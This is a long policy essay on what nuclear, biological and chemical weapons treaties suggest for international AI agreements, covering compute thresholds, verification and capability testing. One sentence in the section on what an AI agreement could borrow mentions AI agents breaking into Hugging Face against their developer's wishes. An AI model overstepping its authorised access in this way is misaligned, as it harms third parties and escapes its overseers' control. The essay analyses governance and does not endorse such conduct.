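A significant quantity is a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the agency's figure includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. A skilled weapon designer might need less. But two governments that disagree about Iran's intentions can still agree on how many kilograms of nuclear material it has, while the rival AI powers have no comparable number to agree on.

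Inspectors can count only what they know about, which is a serious weakness. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. The agency, which had concentrated on checking whether states' declarations were correct, now also had to check whether they were complete. The reform that followed led in 1997 to a model for an additional protocol, under which a state gives inspectors wider access and more information, including about its uranium mines. Each state decides separately whether to accept it.

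Inspections are also lightest in the countries that have the bomb. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, and only specific items and sites in India, Israel and Pakistan. Under an AI agreement on this pattern, inspectors would examine laboratories in Norway thoroughly and leave most of those in California and Beijing alone. The imbalance was tolerable under the NPT because the treaty's main purpose was to stop new countries from getting the bomb. The most dangerous AI systems are likely to appear first in the countries that lead in AI, so an AI agreement would have to provide for inspections there.

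### Whether the treaty worked

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, gave the NPT much of the credit, noting that more countries had abandoned weapons programmes since 1970 than had begun them. Four countries gave up actual weapons, but only South Africa had built its own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

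The comparison with Kennedy's figure overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, and several things besides the NPT helped avert it. Bombs are expensive, and the United States had promised to protect countries such as Japan and West Germany.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, claiming that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. That is an achievement, though Iraq got some way towards a bomb while party to the treaty without the inspectors noticing.

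The treaty's effect is hard to isolate in most statistical studies because countries with no interest in the bomb are more likely to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries don't want the bomb and all of them join, while the other 20 want it and stay out. Members would then be much less likely than non-members to build the bomb, even if the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews the research with this problem in mind. Of 13 quantitative studies, six found less proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

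In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu built a statistical model that includes each country's estimated probability of ratifying the NPT. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were similar in the model, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

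This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrained its members, but the matching works only if the model accounts for how much each government wanted nuclear weapons. Governments that want them have strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this problem and found that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. A weaker one could still have exaggerated the effect, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An early AI agreement would be just as hard to judge, because the first governments to sign would probably be those that already meant to be careful.

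### The states outside

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test did not violate the treaty because India was not a party to it.

The main suppliers of nuclear technology responded by coordinating their exports. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began the talks that created the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An earlier committee of NPT parties had drawn up a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards, but the new group could include France, which was not then an NPT party. The group's guidelines have since grown to cover reactors, enrichment equipment, related technology and "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, according to the IAEA glossary.

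A treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, but a group of suppliers can restrict that country without its consent. This works only if few countries can supply the goods and all of them keep to the restrictions.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities, which shut India out of most nuclear trade. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions on both, eased them within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In September 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the safeguards rule. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

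Supporters could fairly say that the exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection and that decades of isolation had not disarmed India. But other governments could see that a country with a large market and strategic value might refuse the treaty, build the bomb and eventually get the trade that the treaty offered to countries that went without it. Pakistan asked for the same terms and the United States refused. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, arguing that an older agreement covered them. So the exemption also weakened the suppliers' unity, on which the arrangement depended.

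The penalties for Pakistan had already been uneven. The United States tolerated its nuclear programme during the 1980s, when Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut off most aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later turned out to have sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel has faced even less pressure. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States has not seriously pressed it to join the NPT since 1969.

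North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. CSIS, however, counts North Korea as the one country that has left. The dispute made no practical difference. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and repeatedly tightened them, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

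Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites later that month.

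A government comparing these two cases might conclude that leaving and finishing a bomb is safer than remaining under inspection without one. The cases differ in other ways, since an attack on North Korea would also have exposed Seoul to its artillery and risked a war with China. Even so, the comparison is damaging to any agreement whose inspectors need governments to tell them the truth.

### The 2026 review conference

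The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. The parties last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

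The negotiators had already weakened the draft to try to reach agreement. They dropped expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

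Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three failures came from deadlock over a single regional issue, and that these conferences should not focus on such issues. This fits 2015, when the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. But Viet said more than one section of the 2026 draft was in difficulty. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects.

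The NPT remains in force, and its inspections do not depend on a review conference adopting a document. But repeated failure to adopt one makes it harder for the parties to adapt the treaty or respond together to a violation. Much of the failure comes from the practice of adopting the document by consensus, which the NPT does not require. The treaty lets a majority of parties call a review conference but does not say how the conference should adopt its conclusions. The drafters of an AI agreement could provide for a majority vote, so that a dispute between two governments would not stop the rest from updating a threshold.

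### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear bomb needs material that is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can duplicate at almost no cost. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot retrieve the copies. North Korea had to build reactors and enrichment plants over decades, but a country could steal a dangerous model in an afternoon. Controls on material would therefore have to take effect before or during training, because they could do little about copies made afterwards.

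Nuclear agreements are a useful precedent even though governments ran the bomb programmes and companies build today's frontier models. The NPT's safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear activity within a state's territory or under its jurisdiction, including private reactors, and a government can be responsible for an AI company in the same way. The companies' financial interests are a harder problem. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would loosen an agreement, whether or not they had reduced the danger.

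The NPT's test-date definition has no good equivalent in AI. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion on the other side of the world, but no instrument outside a laboratory can detect when a model becomes able to help design a pathogen. Even the developer may not know until someone runs the right test. However, Israel is on every list of nuclear-armed states although it has not acknowledged a test, and inspectors count plutonium before any explosion takes place. The significant quantity is therefore a more useful precedent for AI, because it measures an ingredient that can be counted before the danger exists.

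The nearest counterpart to enriched uranium is the specialised chip used to train AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty based on counting these chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They argue that inspectors could track the chips because they are expensive, frontier training needs thousands of them, and the supply chain is concentrated. Nuclear supply was similarly concentrated in the 1970s.

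The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

These numbers can be used to calculate something like the IAEA's conversion times. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed on average, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 1,600 would need about two weeks. An inspectorate could therefore time its visits according to the number of chips a state might have hidden, as the IAEA times its own according to the type of material.

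The comparison is weaker for telling dangerous uses from harmless ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, far below the level needed for a practical bomb, so a large stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself. But the same AI chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used as well as count them.

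Quantity is also a much less reliable guide to danger for AI than for nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. For AI, Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms and data quickly make models trained at any given scale more capable. Suppose that such improvements halved the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce capabilities that had once required 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger figure exceeds the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 and the estimated 5 × 10²⁴ used to train gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that the proposed ban would originally have covered.

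A chip-based agreement would therefore have to revise its numbers far more often than the IAEA does. The annotated draft on the book's website would let the head of a new agency change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. Governments that took decades to trust nuclear inspectors might hesitate to give a new official that much power. But if the agreement used the NPT's amendment rule instead, the threshold would probably never change.

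## What the biological and chemical weapons agreements show

Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium by weight because it doesn't multiply. A limit in grams would mean little for germs, since a government could grow a large stock of anthrax from one hidden vial. AI models pose the same problem because one hidden copy can be used to make many more.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans weapons by purpose rather than by a list of items. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* describes this as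 a test of type, quantity and purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax, but it would struggle to justify a hundred kilograms, or even a few vials of a strain altered to resist the laboratory's own vaccine.

Modern gene editing did not exist in 1972, but Article I covers an edited germ because it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that Article I covers AI-designed pathogens for the same reason. The paper also argues that the convention can deal with language models that make such weapons easier to build, but the convention covers only the weapons. Article I does not ban a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a germ or a toxin and was not designed to deliver one.

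Purpose is also much harder to inspect than quantity. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and it looks the same either way. In September 2001, newspapers revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the work was defensive because they needed to know how the weapon would perform, but some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. Inspectors could not have settled the argument by examining the device, because both sides agreed on what it was.

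Parties to the convention have disagreed about what a biological agent is. Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in 1996. Denmark and the Netherlands held that the convention does not cover insects.

Bijl and colleagues propose that assessors rate each facility from 1 (low risk) to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, instead of trying to prove intent. A facility whose average put it in the top tier could face an investigation. Assessors could then act on dangerous carelessness without accusing a government of making weapons. But averaging the ratings is a mistake. A facility with a germ it could not justify might get a 4 for technical risk and, with good management and a convincing cover story, a 1 for everything else. Its average would be 1.75, far too low for an investigation. AI evaluators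 would make the same mistake if they averaged a model's scores for biology and cyber attack.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union and the United States presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention on 5 August 1971. They and Britain became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who joins. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

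Within a few years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

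Some people who had worked in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were doing the same. That may be a convenient excuse, but the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, could not prove that it had kept its word. In the stag hunt described earlier, each state holds back only if it expects the other to, and a treaty without inspections gave the Soviet Union little reason to expect American restraint.

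The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to study verification in the early 1990s and spent about six years negotiating an inspection protocol. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

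The Soviet case partly supports the American argument, because Biopreparat could easily explain much of its equipment by pointing to its vaccine work. But declarations would have forced the Soviet government to account for many laboratories and to keep that account consistent for years. This would have made cheating harder, though probably not impossible.

The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the results in 2027. By late August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

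That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group works by consensus and that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The group had already failed to finish its report in December 2025. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

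Even a successful session would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up one mechanism to review new science and another to support cooperation on peaceful biology, but its passages on verification mostly cover what later discussions might address. States were also still disputing export controls in August, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some want easier access to materials and technology, and others insist on their right to refuse to supply them.

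The American position on verification is unclear. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. But at the August 2026 session the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could help with verification by detecting unusual bioengineering in genetic data.

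The convention has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, and the eight states outside it include Egypt, Israel and Syria. CBW Events gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It probably deserves some, but generals also had reason to avoid a weapon that might infect their own troops.

### Lists, inspections and trade rules for chemicals

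The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has the same general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. But the CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and inspectors who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

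| List | Examples | When a plant's output must be declared | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Generally above 100 g a year | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

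The thresholds depend on how widely a chemical is used commercially as well as how dangerous it is. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but industry makes it in huge amounts, and a threshold of 100 grams would have given inspectors more reports from harmless factories than they could handle. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, so a member country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.

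Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, because factories and waterworks all over the world use it. An army that drops chlorine on a town still breaks the treaty, since the general-purpose criterion covers it. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists either when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attack was still illegal, but the lists did not require any plant to declare those agents.

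The parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, their first change to the lists, and it took effect the following June. The CWC has a simpler procedure for technical changes, which parliaments don't have to ratify. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide together. An AI agreement could borrow this procedure, which is far better than the NPT's amendment rule. But the new rule still took effect more than two years after the attack, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

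The trade bans gave companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty. The main American chemical industry association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied the Senate to approve the CWC. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's bans on trade with non-members may not explain why nearly every country joined. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, but the Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many without any such ban. The threat of lost trade probably works best on a country with a large chemical industry and a legislature that listens to that industry.

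The rule also penalises Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry but cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. If an AI agreement copied the rule without an exception, its parties would cut themselves off from the island that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel signed in 1993 but never ratified. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's absence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, which other governments believe has a large chemical arsenal, had little legal trade to lose by staying out.

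### Parties that cheat

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 to avoid an American attack. That August, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it, but called off the attack after agreeing with Russia that Syria would join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had shipped the last of them out of the country.

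Syrian forces nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that the government had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the CWC's parties voted to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself. Russia opposed this but could not veto it. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights.

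Rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The OPCW has since restored Syria's rights, and in August 2026 Syria's new authorities and the OPCW dealt with another 42 munitions from the old programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. So the original handover was probably incomplete.

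A member that cheats can be more dangerous than a country that never joined, because other countries lower their guard and may share technology with it. The clearest example is the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological arsenal while the United States gave up its own. Syria also broke its promise, but it lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it would have kept as a non-party, and the OPCW had the staff and authority to investigate what it did next. The danger comes from membership without inspection, and an AI agreement would repeat it if countries signed before verification was in place.

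But inspection does not guarantee punishment. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia, a party to the CWC, of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The CWC lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, so its legality depends on how it is used. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Britain supports Ukraine and is not neutral, but it says OPCW staff confirmed that the methods behind Ukraine's own report were sound. It is now asking the OPCW to independently identify those responsible.

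### What an AI agreement could borrow

A purpose-based ban alone would not cover most of what worries supporters of an AI agreement. A company that trains a general-purpose model has a peaceful purpose, and nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Such a ban would be useful mainly against a government or group that built an AI system to make weapons, even if it used a method the drafters had not foreseen.

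With a list of numerical thresholds, honest developers know when they must test or report, and inspectors know where to go. The training limits that Scher and colleagues propose would work like a CWC schedule and have the same weakness, since a dangerous model could fall just below the limit. A general-purpose criterion could cover a developer that stayed below the limit on purpose.

The BWC's phrase about types and quantities also suggests a better test for AI than asking what a whole model is for. Drafters could ask whether a particular ability has a peaceful justification for the people who get it. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need a model that helps it modify a virus, but an anonymous member of the public almost certainly does not.

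Civilian researchers use many of the AI tools that a weapons programme would want, just as they use fermenters, but the risks differ between tools. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants worried most about general-purpose models, which give more people access to dangerous knowledge, while others worried about specialised biological design tools, which may let experts do things that nobody could do before. A single threshold would suit one of these badly, so drafters may need separate lists, as the CWC has for sarin and phosgene.

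### Whether a ban on AI-made biological weapons is realistic

James Lewis (2026) calls demands for an international agreement on this subject "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written in August for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He argues that Cold War agreements rested on a shared fear of nuclear war, which leaders had learned from the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He sees no shared fear of AI. In his view, China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

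Lewis adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, but that an agreement without China would have limited value. China might also negotiate only to slow the United States down. He says that in past talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Drafters should take this seriously, because a limit on training compute set just above the largest Chinese model would restrict only American companies.

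Lewis also thinks AI changes less than people fear. He considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this leaves out Japan's germ warfare in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The salad bars were in Oregon, where members of a religious cult gave about 750 people salmonella in 1984. The well-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used sarin, a chemical weapon.

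The Tokyo attack undermines his argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult responsible, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons, so they were not easy to make even for a group with money and trained scientists. An AI model that could find such a group's mistakes would matter a great deal. Fear of infection also might not deter people who hope for the end of the world.

He was also too pessimistic about China's willingness to talk, since Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue within weeks of his article. It is less clear whether they will discuss biology. In *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio*, Heslop and Keep recommended beginning with tools that could help build chemical and biological weapons, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, considered military AI a more promising subject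 and warned that distrust over COVID-19 would complicate talks on misuse. The Shenzhen summit fits CNAS's view better, because the understanding Bessent described there was about military decisions.

In September Amodei asked the UN Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The ban itself would add little for the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), who include the United States, China and Russia. Article I already forbids them to develop such weapons by any method, and Article IV obliges them to take any necessary measures to prevent their development on their territory.

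This supports the best reply to Lewis, who himself wants to start from existing agreements. At a review conference, the parties could record their understanding that Article IV requires each of them to stop AI developers from giving the public substantial help with biological weapons. They have filled a similar gap before. Article I does not mention the *use* of biological weapons, but several review conferences have confirmed that use violates it. This approach would not require parliaments to ratify a new treaty or China to accept limits on the size of its models.

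Compliance would also be easier to verify than it is under the BWC. An outside tester could ask any public model, Chinese or American, the same questions and check whether it gave dangerous help, without entering a laboratory or guessing at anyone's intentions.

But review conferences normally work by consensus, so Russia or Iran could block the text. Users could strip the protections from an open-weight model after it had passed the test. Tests of public models would reveal nothing about a model that a government kept for its own weapons scientists. Those scientists would be about as hard to catch as Biopreparat was.

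## Choosing what the definition measures

If the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to stop AI developers from giving the public substantial help with such weapons, each government would still have to work out which models the agreement covered. Drafters could define a dangerous model by any of four measures found in existing laws: the computing power that went into it, what it can do in tests, the harm it could cause, or what people do with it and how it behaves.

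*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, recommends asking how early people can know whether a model crosses a threshold, how hard the thing being measured is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. An agreement between rival states also needs a definition that is hard to game and won't go out of date before the parties can revise it.

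### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training compute is easy to calculate. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if they ran at 40% of full speed. A company has to reserve its chips before training starts, so it knows roughly what the total will be. Under the Act, developers are therefore expected to know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold, and they have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

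Outsiders have a harder time measuring the total, because they can't determine it from the finished model. An inspector would need records from the data centre, and a rival state would need permission to see them.

Developers can also stay below the compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it a little further on new material), reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or have a model do far more computing when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California and New York, whose laws apply above 10²⁶ operations, add a developer's fine-tuning to the total. But *Beyond Training* found no threshold in force that counts the computing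 a model does when it answers.

A compute threshold goes out of date as training methods and data improve, even if nobody games it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need a third of that in a year and a ninth, or about 10²⁴, in two years. The EU's threshold may already be out of date, since it was the same in July 2026 as when the Act took effect in August 2024.

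Nobody knows the real rate, and the choice of estimate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate, for progress with the size of the model and its data held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

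The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then wrote capability as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way and varied the compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying the compute by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about 6. But each family contained only four models, and the three families gave very different answers. Ho and colleagues' full range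 runs from 1, meaning no improvement at all, to 50.

The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would limit training by counting chips. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This is arguably the right measure for a treaty, since a developer trying to stay below a threshold would look for the method that needs the least compute. But the figure of 60 depends on weights chosen by judgement, so it is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

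Researchers also disagree about where the improvement comes from. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of it may be a by-product of larger training runs, because some methods reach their full benefit only at great scale. If that is right, a limit on large runs would also slow the progress that makes the limit obsolete, and a small hidden cluster would gain less than the headline rates imply. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests instead that most of the gains may come from better data, which could help small runs too.

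The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A compute threshold that covers only the most advanced models one year will therefore cover many ordinary ones a few years later. California's law tells a state agency to recommend updates every year so that its definition keeps applying to frontier models, which would probably mean raising the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would have to do the same, even though this would bring in more and more developers. *The Closing Window* concedes that the method would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

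### Capability in tests

The EU uses compute mainly as a stand-in for capability. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can avoid having it classified as a systemic risk by showing that it lacks the capabilities to pose one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below that figure, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. California requires the largest developers to publish the capability thresholds they use and assess their models against them, but lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

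Evaluators measure capability by giving a model tasks. They might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, have it try to break into a practice network, or compare how well volunteers do a task with and without its help. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A threshold based on that capability would still apply as training gets cheaper, because the instructions would be just as dangerous. A rival state can also repeat the tests on any public model, though it would need access to test an unreleased one.

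The main drawback of a capability-based definition for a treaty is that nobody can test a model's abilities until the model, or at least an early version of it, exists. Before then, a developer can only forecast them. A rule that relied on capability alone could not require a company to secure its data centre before training began.

The results also depend on how hard the testers try. Ho and colleagues point out that scores can change a lot with the wording of the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of computing it may use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt, 52% with seven and 88% with twenty. If a treaty classified a model as dangerous when its chance of at least one success reached 50%, a tester who allowed one attempt would clear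 this model and a tester who allowed seven would restrict it.

A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer a test that allows only one attempt at each task, because the model is then less likely to reach the threshold. A criminal who can tell a success from a failure would keep trying. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the task, and these conditions should resemble those available to a determined attacker.

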